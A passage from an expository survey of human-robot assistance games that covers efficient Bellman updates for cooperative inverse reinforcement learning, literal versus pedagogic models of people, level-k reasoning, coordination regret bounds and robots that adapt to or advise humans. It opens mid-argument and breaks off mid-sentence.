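A prescription names one of the human's actions for each possible goal, so she has |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| prescriptions. Two drinks and two things to drink from make 2² = 4, while 20 actions and 10 goals make 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. At every step, the coordinator would have to combine each of these with each of the robot's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had removed the growing histories from the problem, but acknowledged that its action space was still much larger.

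Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the planner never has to list the human's prescriptions. Their method starts from the robot's side, with a *conditional plan*. This consists of an action aᴿ for the robot to take now and a follow-up plan v(aᴴ) for each action aᴴ that the human might take. Once the plan is fixed, her problem is easy. She knows the state, she knows θ, and she knows how the robot will react to anything she does. The planner can therefore work out her best action for one goal at a time:

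α(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α′(s′, θ)

The sum is over possible next states s′. On the left, α(s, θ) is the value of the plan when the state is s and the goal is θ. On the right, α′ is the value of the follow-up plan v(aᴴ). A *Bellman update* calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it, and this equation does so with the human's choice built in. With 20 actions and 10 goals, the planner now checks 200 options for each state and plan instead of 10¹³. The result is still optimal because the planner discards only actions that the human would have no reason to take.

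The planner can handle the goals separately, even though what the robot learns from a teacup depends on what the person would have taken if she had wanted coffee. A conditional plan specifies the robot's reaction to the teacup itself, so the planner can leave beliefs out until the end, when it weights each plan's values by the prior.

In the drinks example, the robot has four plans. One is to brew coffee if the human takes a mug and tea if she takes a teacup. Her best action is then to take a mug when she wants coffee, for a reward of 1, and a teacup when she wants tea, for a reward of 0.9, so the plan is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. The opposite plan is worth 0.94, always brewing coffee is worth 0.6, and always brewing tea is worth 0.4. The first plan is the best, as before.

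Malik and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cooking task in which a human and a robot each add one ingredient at a time and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 394.5 seconds to find the best policy and theirs took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times less. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of its 16 GB of memory, while theirs solved the task with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while theirs took five seconds.

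The same change improved an approximate method that samples possible futures instead of working through all of them. With four ingredients and four recipes, the average reward rose from 0.43 to 0.63 when each method used 30,000 samples. An average reward of 1 means always making the right dish.

In these 2018 timings, extra recipes no longer added much computing time, but extra ingredients still did. Each ingredient gives the human another possible action, and each of the robot's plans needs a response to every action she might take, so the number of plans still grows very fast. A better update cannot remove the problem altogether, because Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best joint reward, even with a central planner. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe planning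 over beliefs as intractable for a robot that has to decide as it goes along. Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer; their own game has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰.

### Adding the interaction to the state

A planner can use a much simpler model if the human has no private information that matters. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) deliberately leaves out beliefs and any reasoning about what the other party is thinking. Instead, it adds an *interaction context* to the task state, which describes who has the authority to act and how much attention the human is paying.

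In the full paper, *From Proposal to Execution* (2026), the AI system proposes an action, and the context determines what happens next. If the system has full autonomy, it carries out the action. If it is only an adviser, the human accepts the proposal with some probability ρ and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. If she is barely paying attention, a recovery routine may take over. The human and the AI system can have different rewards, transition probabilities and discount factors, and ρ depends on how good the proposal looks under the human's. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state, the context and the proposal, so the combined problem is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

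In the paper's example, a human and a robot have to choose one of three bridges. The human is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.2, while the robot's is 0.99. Left to herself she takes the safe bridge, worth 16.6. The robot on its own would take another, worth about 120. The third bridge has a high initial cost and a large payoff later, and it is worth about 132 if the robot suggests it and she agrees. The value of giving this advice is

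132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ)

which is more than 120 only if ρ is at least 0.90. When she is attentive and ρ is 0.95, advice is worth about 126. When she is distracted and ρ is 0.2, it is worth about 40, and the robot should cross by itself. (The 16.6 uses her discount factor and the other two values use the robot's. With 0.99 throughout, the threshold would be 0.89, so in this case it makes little difference.)

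Shekhar and colleagues also ran the model on a simulated grid with three bridges. Just above the second bridge, the best advice depended on the human's attention. At the three lower levels of attention, the system should tell her to go left, away from the bridge, and at the two higher levels it should tell her to cross. These simulations used a formula in place of a real person, so they show how the planner responds to an assumed acceptance rate, not how often people take such advice.

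This planner is simpler because it can observe the interaction context and already has the human's rewards, which it needs to calculate ρ. If her goal were private, the state would again have a hidden part and the MDP would become a POMDP. Like Fern and colleagues, Shekhar and colleagues treat the human as part of the environment, so their model gives her no reason to reach for a teacup just to tell the robot something.

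### Who will follow the coordinator?

The coordinator's plan works only if both parties carry out their prescriptions. The network-defense programs can do that because they all run the same algorithm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the assumption that someone can program both a human and a robot "clearly infeasible in reality", but they suggest that the optimal pair of policies might still help train people to be better teachers.

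People would certainly need training to follow some prescriptions. In one of Malik and colleagues' cooking games, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. The optimal plan has her add tomatoes if she wants soup and do nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but both dishes need bread and meat, so adding either might confuse the robot. The robot should notice that she did not add tomatoes and start on the sandwich. But a real person may do nothing for some other reason, such as looking for the bread knife.

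Malik and colleagues also simulated humans who depart from the plan. With three ingredients and four recipes, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human acted with the robot's reactions in mind, even if she made some mistakes. When she cooked as though the robot were not learning from her, the success rate fell to about 70%, or about 40% if she also made mistakes.

The method can allow for the human's mistakes in advance. The planner replaces the maximum in the update with a probability for each of her actions, giving better actions higher probabilities. How good an action is still depends on how the robot will react, so the method assumes that she knows the robot's plan even when she doesn't act on it perfectly.

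If she doesn't know it, the two may use different codes, as they could with the paperclips and staples. In the drinks example, a robot that follows the best plan and a person who follows the reverse one would earn −0.06 on average instead of 0.96.

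## How should each interpret the other's actions?

A robot with the wrong code for teacups misreads the person because it is wrong about her policy. Even when nobody has a code in mind, it can make the same kind of mistake by assuming that she is trying to teach it something when she isn't, or the reverse.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate this with a robot that has to find out whether people may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is fine. Suppose it starts at even odds, and then sees a woman take the pavement to a place she could have reached just as easily across the grass. If she only wants to get there, she takes either route with equal probability when the grass is allowed, and always takes the pavement when it isn't. The probability that the grass is allowed falls to

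(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 1/3

But if she is trying to teach the robot the rule, she would have walked on the grass whenever it was allowed. Since she stayed on the pavement, the probability that walking on the grass is allowed falls to zero.

Milli and Dragan call a person *literal* if she only pursues her goal and *pedagogic* if she also chooses her actions to inform the robot about it. A *literal robot* assumes the person is literal, and a *pragmatic robot* assumes she is pedagogic. A pragmatic robot therefore infers too much from a literal person's actions, and a literal robot infers too little from a pedagogic person's.

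### A formula for imperfect choices

People make mistakes, so a robot that expects perfect choices will sooner or later see something it considered impossible. The usual remedy is the *Boltzmann model*, also called noisy rationality:

π(a | s; θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is θ, including the rewards that follow later, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ she could take. The parameter β sets how reliably she picks better actions, much as λ did in the grid experiment. When β is very large, she almost always takes the best action, or picks evenly among several that tie. If one of two actions is worth a point more than the other, she takes it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5.

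The formula is a special case of a rule from psychology and econometrics. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains that it is also the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which infers a reward function from people's choices between a model's outputs. RLHF developers usually treat β as a fixed number.

The Boltzmann model is an odd model of a fallible person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that she would have to know the value of every action perfectly to err with exactly the probabilities it assigns. Systematic errors are a bigger problem than random ones. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choices concludes that the nearby reward can't be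 much worse than the larger one. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed the robot's inferences far more than her irrationality did.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate a robot's model of a person must be for the robot to infer her reward. They proved that when actions are continuous, the model can be as close as you like to her actual policy and still lead the robot to a wildly wrong reward. The proof is rather artificial, because it changes her probabilities of taking exactly the actions the robot happened to see. They also proved that under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Roughly, the condition is that if she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her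 more likely to choose vanilla. Many common biases satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that doesn't.

The formula does not specify what Q measures. It describes a literal human if Q is the value of her action when she works alone, and a pedagogic human if Q includes how the robot will react.

### Teaching and interpreting at once

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, used a Q that includes the robot's reaction. In their version of the assistance game, the robot moves first in each round and the human sees its move before making hers. Writing b for the robot's belief about θ, the two rules are

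π(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ π(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) b(θ)

where ∝ means "proportional to". These rules are circular. The value of her action depends on what the robot will conclude from it. What the robot concludes depends on how likely she was to take that action under each goal, and that depends on the action's value. A *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium* is a fixed point of the two rules: given how the robot interprets her actions, her choices follow the first, and given how she chooses, its interpretations follow the second. Fisac and colleagues find one at each step, working backwards from the end of the task.

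One test used ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen task with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast, and salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. Both the human and the robot can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast, and the human can't tell the robot which dish she wants. In one run she wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits on her second turn. The pragmatic robot infers that a pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. The literal robot sees the same actions but sticks with salad and spoils the meal.

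With four possible recipes, the pairs made the right dish this often:

| Pair | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal human, literal robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The human and the robot both change between the table's rows, so the table doesn't show which change helped. Malik and colleagues varied them separately in cooking simulations. A human who didn't teach succeeded at most about 70% of the time. A rational pedagogic human succeeded every time with either a pragmatic robot or a literal robot that expected rational choices, and 75% of the time with a literal robot that expected Boltzmann choices. Most of the improvement therefore came from the human's teaching rather than from the robot's expecting it.

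Equilibria of this kind need not be unique, as Fisac and colleagues note, so the two can still end up with different codes.

### Four imaginary players

Finding the fixed point is expensive. Behavioral economists have a cheaper way to model people who reason about each other, called *level-k* reasoning. A level-0 player ignores everyone else, a level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stop at level 3:

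- **H0** is a human who works as though the robot weren't there. She makes Boltzmann choices based on the value of each action to someone working alone.
- **R1** is a naive robot that assumes it is watching H0. It updates its belief accordingly and acts on the result, with some Boltzmann noise of its own.
- **H2** is a pedagogic human who assumes she is working with R1. She values each action by how R1 is likely to respond to it.
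- **R3** is a pragmatic robot that assumes it is watching H2.

Only R3 has to exist. It simulates the other three in order to interpret what a real person does.

Their example is a building task with two possible shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and then the robot will each add one more. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. Let b be the robot's prior probability that the human wants the low shape.

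Start with R1, and suppose H0 makes no mistakes. If she wants the low shape, she must place her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, both placements are equally good, so she picks the side half the time. When R1 sees a block at the side, its belief in the low shape becomes

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the *inference ceiling*, which is 1/3 when b = 0.2. R1 will put its own block at the side only if it considers the low shape more likely than not, and 2b/(1 + b) is greater than 1/2 only when b is greater than 1/3. Below that, R1 puts its block on top and builds the tall shape. If the human instead puts her block on top, R1 is certain that she wants the tall shape and finishes it with a block at the side, so she gets the tall shape whatever she does. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes that she is perfectly rational.

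H2 can do better because R1 is noisy. With b = 0.2 and R1's noise parameter set to 1, R1 responds to a block at the side with another at the side 34% of the time. It responds to a block on top with another on top only 12% of the time. From these figures she can work out what each placement is worth:

| She wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

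A human who wants the tall shape should now put her block on top rather than treat the two placements as equally good, because a block at the side might lead R1 to think she wants the low shape. If H2 always takes the better option, she places her block at the side only when she wants the low shape. R3 therefore raises its probability of the low shape from 0.2 to 1 when it sees a block at the side, and places its own block at the side. It would do the same from a prior of 0.01, where R1's probability could rise only to about 0.02.

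Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated the beliefs they report for this task, without human participants. R1's belief levels off at the ceiling however rational they assume the human to be, while R3's approaches 1 as the human's β increases.

How rational H2 has to be depends on how noisy the imaginary robot, R1, is. With the settings above, R3's belief after seeing a block at the side is only 0.42 if it assumes that her β is 2, but 0.71 if it assumes 5. If R1 is much less noisy, with a parameter of 10, it almost never makes the mistake she was guarding against, so the two placements are worth nearly the same to her. With her β still at 5, R3's belief then barely moves from 0.2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that her β would have to grow exponentially with R1's parameter to keep the signal clear. They leave R1 noisy and take the limit in which she is perfectly rational, where even a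 tiny preference determines her choice.

### When one round is enough

R3 and H2 come from one round of best responses, starting from the naive robot. One round doesn't give an optimal pair in general, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that it does in games they call *action-separable*, which meet two conditions. First, no action is H2's best choice for more than one goal, so each goal has its own signal. Second, a team whose robot knew the goal from the start could take the signaling action without losing anything.

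The proof is that the human's first action identifies her goal, and from then on the two can play as if the robot had always known it. No pair can beat a team that knew the goal all along, so this pair must be optimal.

Both conditions exclude many games. A person who can take down only a mug or a teacup can't signal ten different drinks in one move. If an action is best for two goals, it only narrows the robot's guess, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such games to future work. The requirement that signals carry no penalty rules out most of the examples so far. Reaching for a teacup had a penalty of 0.1, and the woman who made one paperclip and one staple gave up 0.02 to show that she wanted both. Teaching was worthwhile in those games, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

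For games that qualify, the method is about as fast as planning with a known goal. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each party. The algorithm also checks the conditions and reports failure if they don't hold.

### Is it safer not to expect a lesson?

R3 is right about a block at the side only if people who want the tall shape really do start on top. Suppose some of them don't. With b = 0.2, the possible pairs earn the following on average:

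| Human | Robot | She wants the low shape | She wants the tall shape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The worst pairing is a pragmatic robot with a literal human. A literal human who wants the tall shape puts her block at the side half the time, and the robot then confidently builds the low shape.

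Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs come in this order, allowing for ties, in every game with a shared reward. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to the pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve her result. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does, because she adapted to that robot. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't improve the result either. A robot that misjudges the human therefore does at least as well by wrongly assuming she is literal as by wrongly assuming she is pedagogic.

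By the proof, the pragmatic robot still does best when people really do teach. To test this in practice, Milli and Dragan used data from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), a paper first presented in 2016. Sixty people moved around a grid with tiles of three colors. Each color was either safe or lost them two points, which makes eight possible reward functions. Some people were told only to score points. The others knew that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they themselves would earn a bonus based on that person's points. This second group taught quite visibly, for example by lingering on safe colored tiles and going back and forth over them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the first group. A standard learning algorithm that treated demonstrators as literal still learned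 more from the people who were teaching.

Milli and Dragan then had a literal and a pragmatic robot infer the reward function from these routes. The pragmatic robot used a model that cognitive scientists had fitted to the same kind of data. As expected, it did worse than the literal robot with people who were just scoring points. It also did slightly worse with people who were teaching, but the difference was not statistically significant.

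One reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it in the way the model predicts. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were scoring points, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed, which would still have left the pragmatic robot ahead. So people must also have departed from the model in other ways, and the literal robot did better with those.

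Inferences did not improve when Milli and Dragan tried the obvious fix of letting the robot allow for a mixture, even though their model predicted people's routes much better. Better predictions need not improve inferences, because some actions matter more than others. Suppose only people who want tea open the tea tin. A robot that badly underestimates how often they open it makes poor predictions, but it still correctly infers that someone who opens it wants tea. An error about the kettle, which everybody uses, would mislead it.

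*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) describes a robot that keeps a probability for each of several level-k human policies and updates it as the person acts. In simulations, this gave lower costs than responding only to the most likely level. But the simulated humans followed policies on the robot's list, and the method can't identify behavior that isn't on it.

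There is also some evidence for the pragmatic robot. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot in which 12 people cooked with both kinds of robot on a screen. The pragmatic robot did significantly better with five possible recipes and no better with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, but all had been told which robot expected to be taught, and ten had technical backgrounds. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) proves that a teacher and a learner who reason about each other can tolerate small differences in their beliefs. This suggests that the robot can tolerate small errors in its model, but mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one may not be a small error.

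### Can people play their part?

H2 has to reason about a robot that is reasoning about her. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) report in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that experiments with level-k models typically find that people manage one to three such steps. Their own study used records of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about cards they can't see themselves. They calculated how often a play should fail if players took every hint literally. People failed 26 percentage points less often than that. AI agents at level 5, the most sophisticated of five levels, failed 22 points less often, but on the conventions that people and agents shared, people were no closer to level 5 than to level 2. The human players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so the results are weak evidence about someone meeting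 a kitchen robot for the first time.

A human who is trying to teach the robot also needs to know what it currently believes, and people judge this from what they can see. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them the robot wasn't learning, but its gaze and scripted responses made it seem to be, and people exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing in response.

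Designers can make a robot's belief about the user's goal easier to read. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot helps a user towards a goal by moving in ways that reveal which goal it has inferred, and it leaves her more control when it is unsure. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 using a real robot arm, users understood the robot's belief better and needed less effort to control it. People can also infer what a machine's message leaves out. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) found that people doing a time-critical monitoring task could work out what an assistant's incomplete alerts referred to, and that they preferred an assistant that relied on them to do so.

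### Average reward or control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot responds more readily to human cues whether or not its model of the person is accurate. This gives the person more control over the outcome.

The block task supports them. Someone who wants the low shape gets it from the pragmatic robot even if she has never thought about teaching, because she would have put her block at the side anyway. She can't get it from the literal robot. The pragmatic robot fails only people who want the tall shape and start at the side, and they could have started on top. Milli and Dragan's ranking is also correct here, but it compares averages that assume the robot's prior is accurate.

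If the prior is wrong, the comparison can come out differently. Let q be the true share of people who want the low shape, and f the share of those wanting the tall shape who start on top because they are teaching. The others choose at random. When b is below 1/3, the pragmatic robot earns more on average if

2q > (1 − q)(1 − f)

If q really is 0.2, the pragmatic robot earns more only if more than half of the people who want the tall shape are teaching. If q is 0.4, it earns more even if none of them are.

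An experiment could measure both quantities, but the recorded routes that Milli and Dragan used can't answer the question of control. The people on the grid never saw how a robot interpreted their demonstrations, so they couldn't correct it. A better test would give people a robot with a wrong prior and let them try several times, without telling them how it interprets their actions. It should record how often each person gets what she wants, and whether people who want the tall shape learn to start on top.

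The task also has to make players at different levels act differently. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) warns that a level-0 and a level-2 player can choose the same action, which then doesn't reveal how far either one reasons. In the block task, anyone who wants the low shape starts at the side whether or not she is teaching, so only the actions of people who want the tall shape could show which robot is right about them.

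## Can the two reach matching policies without being programmed together?

The drinks example has two good codes, with average rewards of 0.96 and 0.94. If the person uses the better code and the robot reads her actions with the other, each follows a policy from a good pair, but the two policies don't match. Every drink is wrong, the penalty for reaching the teacups still applies, and the average reward is −0.04.

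Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, pointed out that such *coordination problems* make it hard to say what a situation is worth. Say a person and a robot are carrying a table out of a room with two doors. Leaving by either door is worth 1 point, but if they pull towards different doors, the table stays where it is. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, summarize Boutilier's remedy: each party picks at random among the best actions until they happen to match. If each attempt discounts the reward by 0.9, the value V of this procedure satisfies

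V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9V

so V is about 0.91. A planner that treats the two as a single team would put it at 1, and would turn down an option worth 0.95 that needs no coordination, such as letting the robot carry the table alone. Boutilier's planner adds the progress of the coordination procedure to the state, so it can see when a coordination problem is worth avoiding.

Once they have matched, they can establish a *convention* by using the same door every time. Fukushima and Puphal, following the philosopher David Lewis, define a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem. Theirs sustains itself because neither party gains by changing doors alone. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) discusses conventions that a designer imposes and conventions that the parties learn.

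### Learning from repeated rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues worked out how well a human and an assistant can learn to coordinate when neither can see the other's policy. The two play T rounds of the simplest assistance game, in which the human takes one action and the assistant responds once. The goals θ₁, …, θ_T may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play starts. In each round, the two receive a shared reward between 0 and 1.

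The assistant sees the reward, unlike the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game. It doesn't know the goal, so it still can't work out what a different response would have earned, but the human can.

The measure of success is *assistance regret*:

R = α · max Σ r(πᴴ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σ r(πᴴₜ, πᴬₜ; θₜ)

The first sum is the reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned over all T rounds. The second sum is the reward the two actually earned with the policies they used in each round. The factor α, here 1 − 1/e or about 0.63, lowers the target. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall from this target per round shrinks towards zero.

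In a small game, this target is too easy. Over 1,000 mornings in the first kitchen example, with 700 coffees and 300 teas, the best pair would earn 1,000 points, so the target is about 632. A robot that always grinds beans earns 700 without learning anything. With ten equally common drinks and ten possible signals, always serving the same drink earns only 100. The target is still about 632, so the two would have to learn a code for most of the drinks to reach it.

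### Why 63%?

The proof that no efficient algorithm can do better uses a game in which the human's action is only a signal. For example, the robot might be able to bring one of many trays, each holding several drinks, and the person is satisfied if the drink she wants is on the tray. She has k signals, and the robot can assign one tray to each. Finding the best joint policy then means choosing k trays that together hold as many different drinks as possible.

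This is the *maximum coverage* problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learner with a higher α could be used as a solver. One would draw goals at random, let the two parties learn for long enough, and check how good their policies have become. So such a learner can exist only if RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve with no false yeses and a limited chance of a false no. Few computer scientists expect RP to contain all of NP.

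Reaching 63% of the best total in the tray game is easy. The planner chooses one tray at a time, always the one that adds the most new drinks. Adding all k trays of the best solution would close the current shortfall, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it, and the planner's choice does at least as well. After k choices, the remaining shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best total, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

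In the general game, the human's actions also matter for their own sake. The planner still only has to search over the assistant's policies, as in Malik and colleagues' method. Each additional action-response pair also helps less when there are already many to choose from. Because of this property, called *submodularity*, an efficient planner can optimize over mixtures of policies and then round the result to a definite policy, keeping at least 63% of the value.

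### Computing and coordinating

That planner chooses both policies before each round and learns the goal afterwards. To use it with two separate parties, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the human run the planner privately and follow its policy for her. The assistant can't see the planner and learns from rewards alone. The regret then splits into two parts:

R = (α × best pair's reward − planner's reward) + (planner's reward − actual reward)

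The first part of the loss comes from limited computation. The second comes from coordination, because the assistant is still learning the responses the planner chose for it.

The assistant keeps a separate learner for each human action, one for the kettle and one for the mug. These learners must adapt whenever the planner switches to another pair, so the human's policy should be stable and the assistant's should adapt quickly. The planner in the proof switches about √T times, and the loss from tracking p switches grows like √(Tp). With p = √T, that gives √(T × √T) = T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms.

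Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, or a tenth of a point per round. The full bound also grows with the number of actions. With ten actions each, it is 100 × T^(3/4) even without its constants and logarithms, which is more than T, the largest possible total reward, until T reaches 100 million. The bound may be far too pessimistic, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say its dependence on the number of actions may be loose. But it does not guarantee that a person and a robot will learn to coordinate within a week.

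A second theorem improves the rate to √T, the best possible up to logarithmic factors, if the parties agree on a code before they start. They share a random string of human actions that signals a switch, and a codebook that translates further actions into a new assistant policy. In a kitchen with two first moves and two responses, played for 10,000 rounds, the string takes 27 rounds, which is long enough that the chance of its ever appearing by accident is at most 1 in 10,000. Communicating the new policy takes another two. For those 29 rounds the person fills kettles and takes down mugs in the prescribed order, whatever she wants to drink. It is an open question whether the parties could achieve √T without agreeing on anything in advance.

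Both theorems require a lot of the human, who has to run an optimization algorithm after every round and follow its output, even while the robot is obviously misreading her. Her algorithm learns from her past goals but never from the robot's responses, so she acts as though the robot were already an ideal partner while it is still learning. The robot needs only a list of its own actions and the rewards it receives. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues accurately call the algorithms decentralized, but the results still depend on the human following a prescribed algorithm.

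If she keeps her ordinary habits instead, the robot can still learn its best response to them. In the first kitchen example, it would then get 76% of drinks right, compared with 70% if it always made coffee. The theorem's guarantee for the pair no longer applies, because nothing leads her to adopt a better code.

The guarantee also fails if goals depend on earlier play. With three goals and only two signals, the best pair of policies in hindsight gets at least two thirds of the rounds right. But because the human and the assistant randomize separately, in each round there is some goal they would get right at most half the time. If a hostile opponent chooses such a goal every round, they get on average at least T/6 fewer of the T rounds right than the best pair. The theorem's assumptions also exclude ordinary cases, such as a person who wants tea today because the robot made coffee yesterday.

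### A human who changes slowly

Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, make only one assumption about the human's behavior, that her policy changes little from one episode to the next. The task has no hidden goal, and the human and the AI see each other's policies at the end of each episode.

If her largest change between episodes is of order 1/√T, the robot's regret grows no faster than about T^0.79. If she can make abrupt changes, achieving low regret is computationally hard under a standard assumption. Regret here compares the robot's performance with that of the best fixed policy it could have used, given what she did. It doesn't measure whether she could have done something better.

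Radanovic and colleagues need a further condition, called *smoothness*, to guarantee anything about the pair's total reward. Roughly, the robot's half of the best pair of policies has to work reasonably well whatever she does. The table with two doors doesn't meet this condition, because a robot that pulls left earns nothing if she pulls right. The result therefore gives no useful guarantee on total reward for tasks that depend on matching arbitrary choices. The robot can still learn which door she uses, provided she keeps using it.

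### When to insist and when to give way

People also change course because of what a robot does. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that plans for this. A person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles. The robot has information that the other bottle is better to pick up first, perhaps because the one she chose is too heavy. If the arm visibly heads for the other bottle, she either switches to it, with a probability called her *adaptability*, or keeps steering towards her own.

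Her current goal and her adaptability are hidden from the robot, so it maintains a belief about both and solves a form of POMDP. When she keeps pulling the joystick back, low adaptability becomes more likely. The robot gets 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other, and loses 0.32 for each step of clear disagreement. Three such steps use up almost all of the extra point, and a fourth makes insisting worse than going to the other bottle, unless she gives way. Without this penalty the robot would ignore her, because only its own actions move the arm.

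In the experiment, 51 people chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then designated the other one as better. Each participant did the task three times with one of three robots. One robot always went to the better bottle, another always helped with the person's choice, and the third used the adaptive policy.

With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people chose the better bottle in the final trial, and 12 chose it at least once. With the obedient robot, which followed the person's choice, 15 of 17 people kept to their original bottle throughout. Teams with the adaptive robot scored significantly higher than teams with the obedient robot and lower than teams with the robot that never gave way. People rated their trust in the adaptive robot at 3.94 out of 5, which was significantly higher than for the robot that never gave way and not significantly different from the obedient robot.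 With groups this small, though, the study could have missed a moderate loss of trust.

The result shows that some people will follow a robot's lead when little is at stake. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, so participants had no strong reason to prefer their first choice. The model also reverses the assistance game, because the robot knows which goal is better. If a person had a good private reason for wanting the left bottle, this robot would mistake it for stubbornness. In simulations, the robot sometimes reached the better bottle even with users who never adapted, because they began by steering straight ahead and it was almost at that bottle by the time it identified them as stubborn.

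### Advice that people may not take

A robot that can only make suggestions cannot insist in this way. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. Their changes raised profits for products in a growth stage but lowered them for products in decline.

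Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe what happens when a person sometimes takes advice as a mixture of two policies:

π_effective = ρ π_advice + (1 − ρ) π_usual

Here ρ is the probability that she accepts the advice, as in Shekhar and colleagues' bridge example, and π_usual is the policy she follows when she declines. The model doesn't include her reasons for declining. If ρ and π_usual are known, finding the best advice again reduces to an ordinary MDP. If the advice ignores ρ, even rare departures from it can make the result arbitrarily worse than following either the advice or her usual policy alone.

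*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a simple example. A user can take a safe option worth 0.5 points or go on to a second choice, where one option wins 1 point and the other loses 1. Without help, she takes the safe option. If she reached the second choice, she would pick at random, for an average of 0.

The optimal plan is to go on and then choose correctly, so a naive assistant recommends both steps. She follows each recommendation with probability ρ, and the expected reward is

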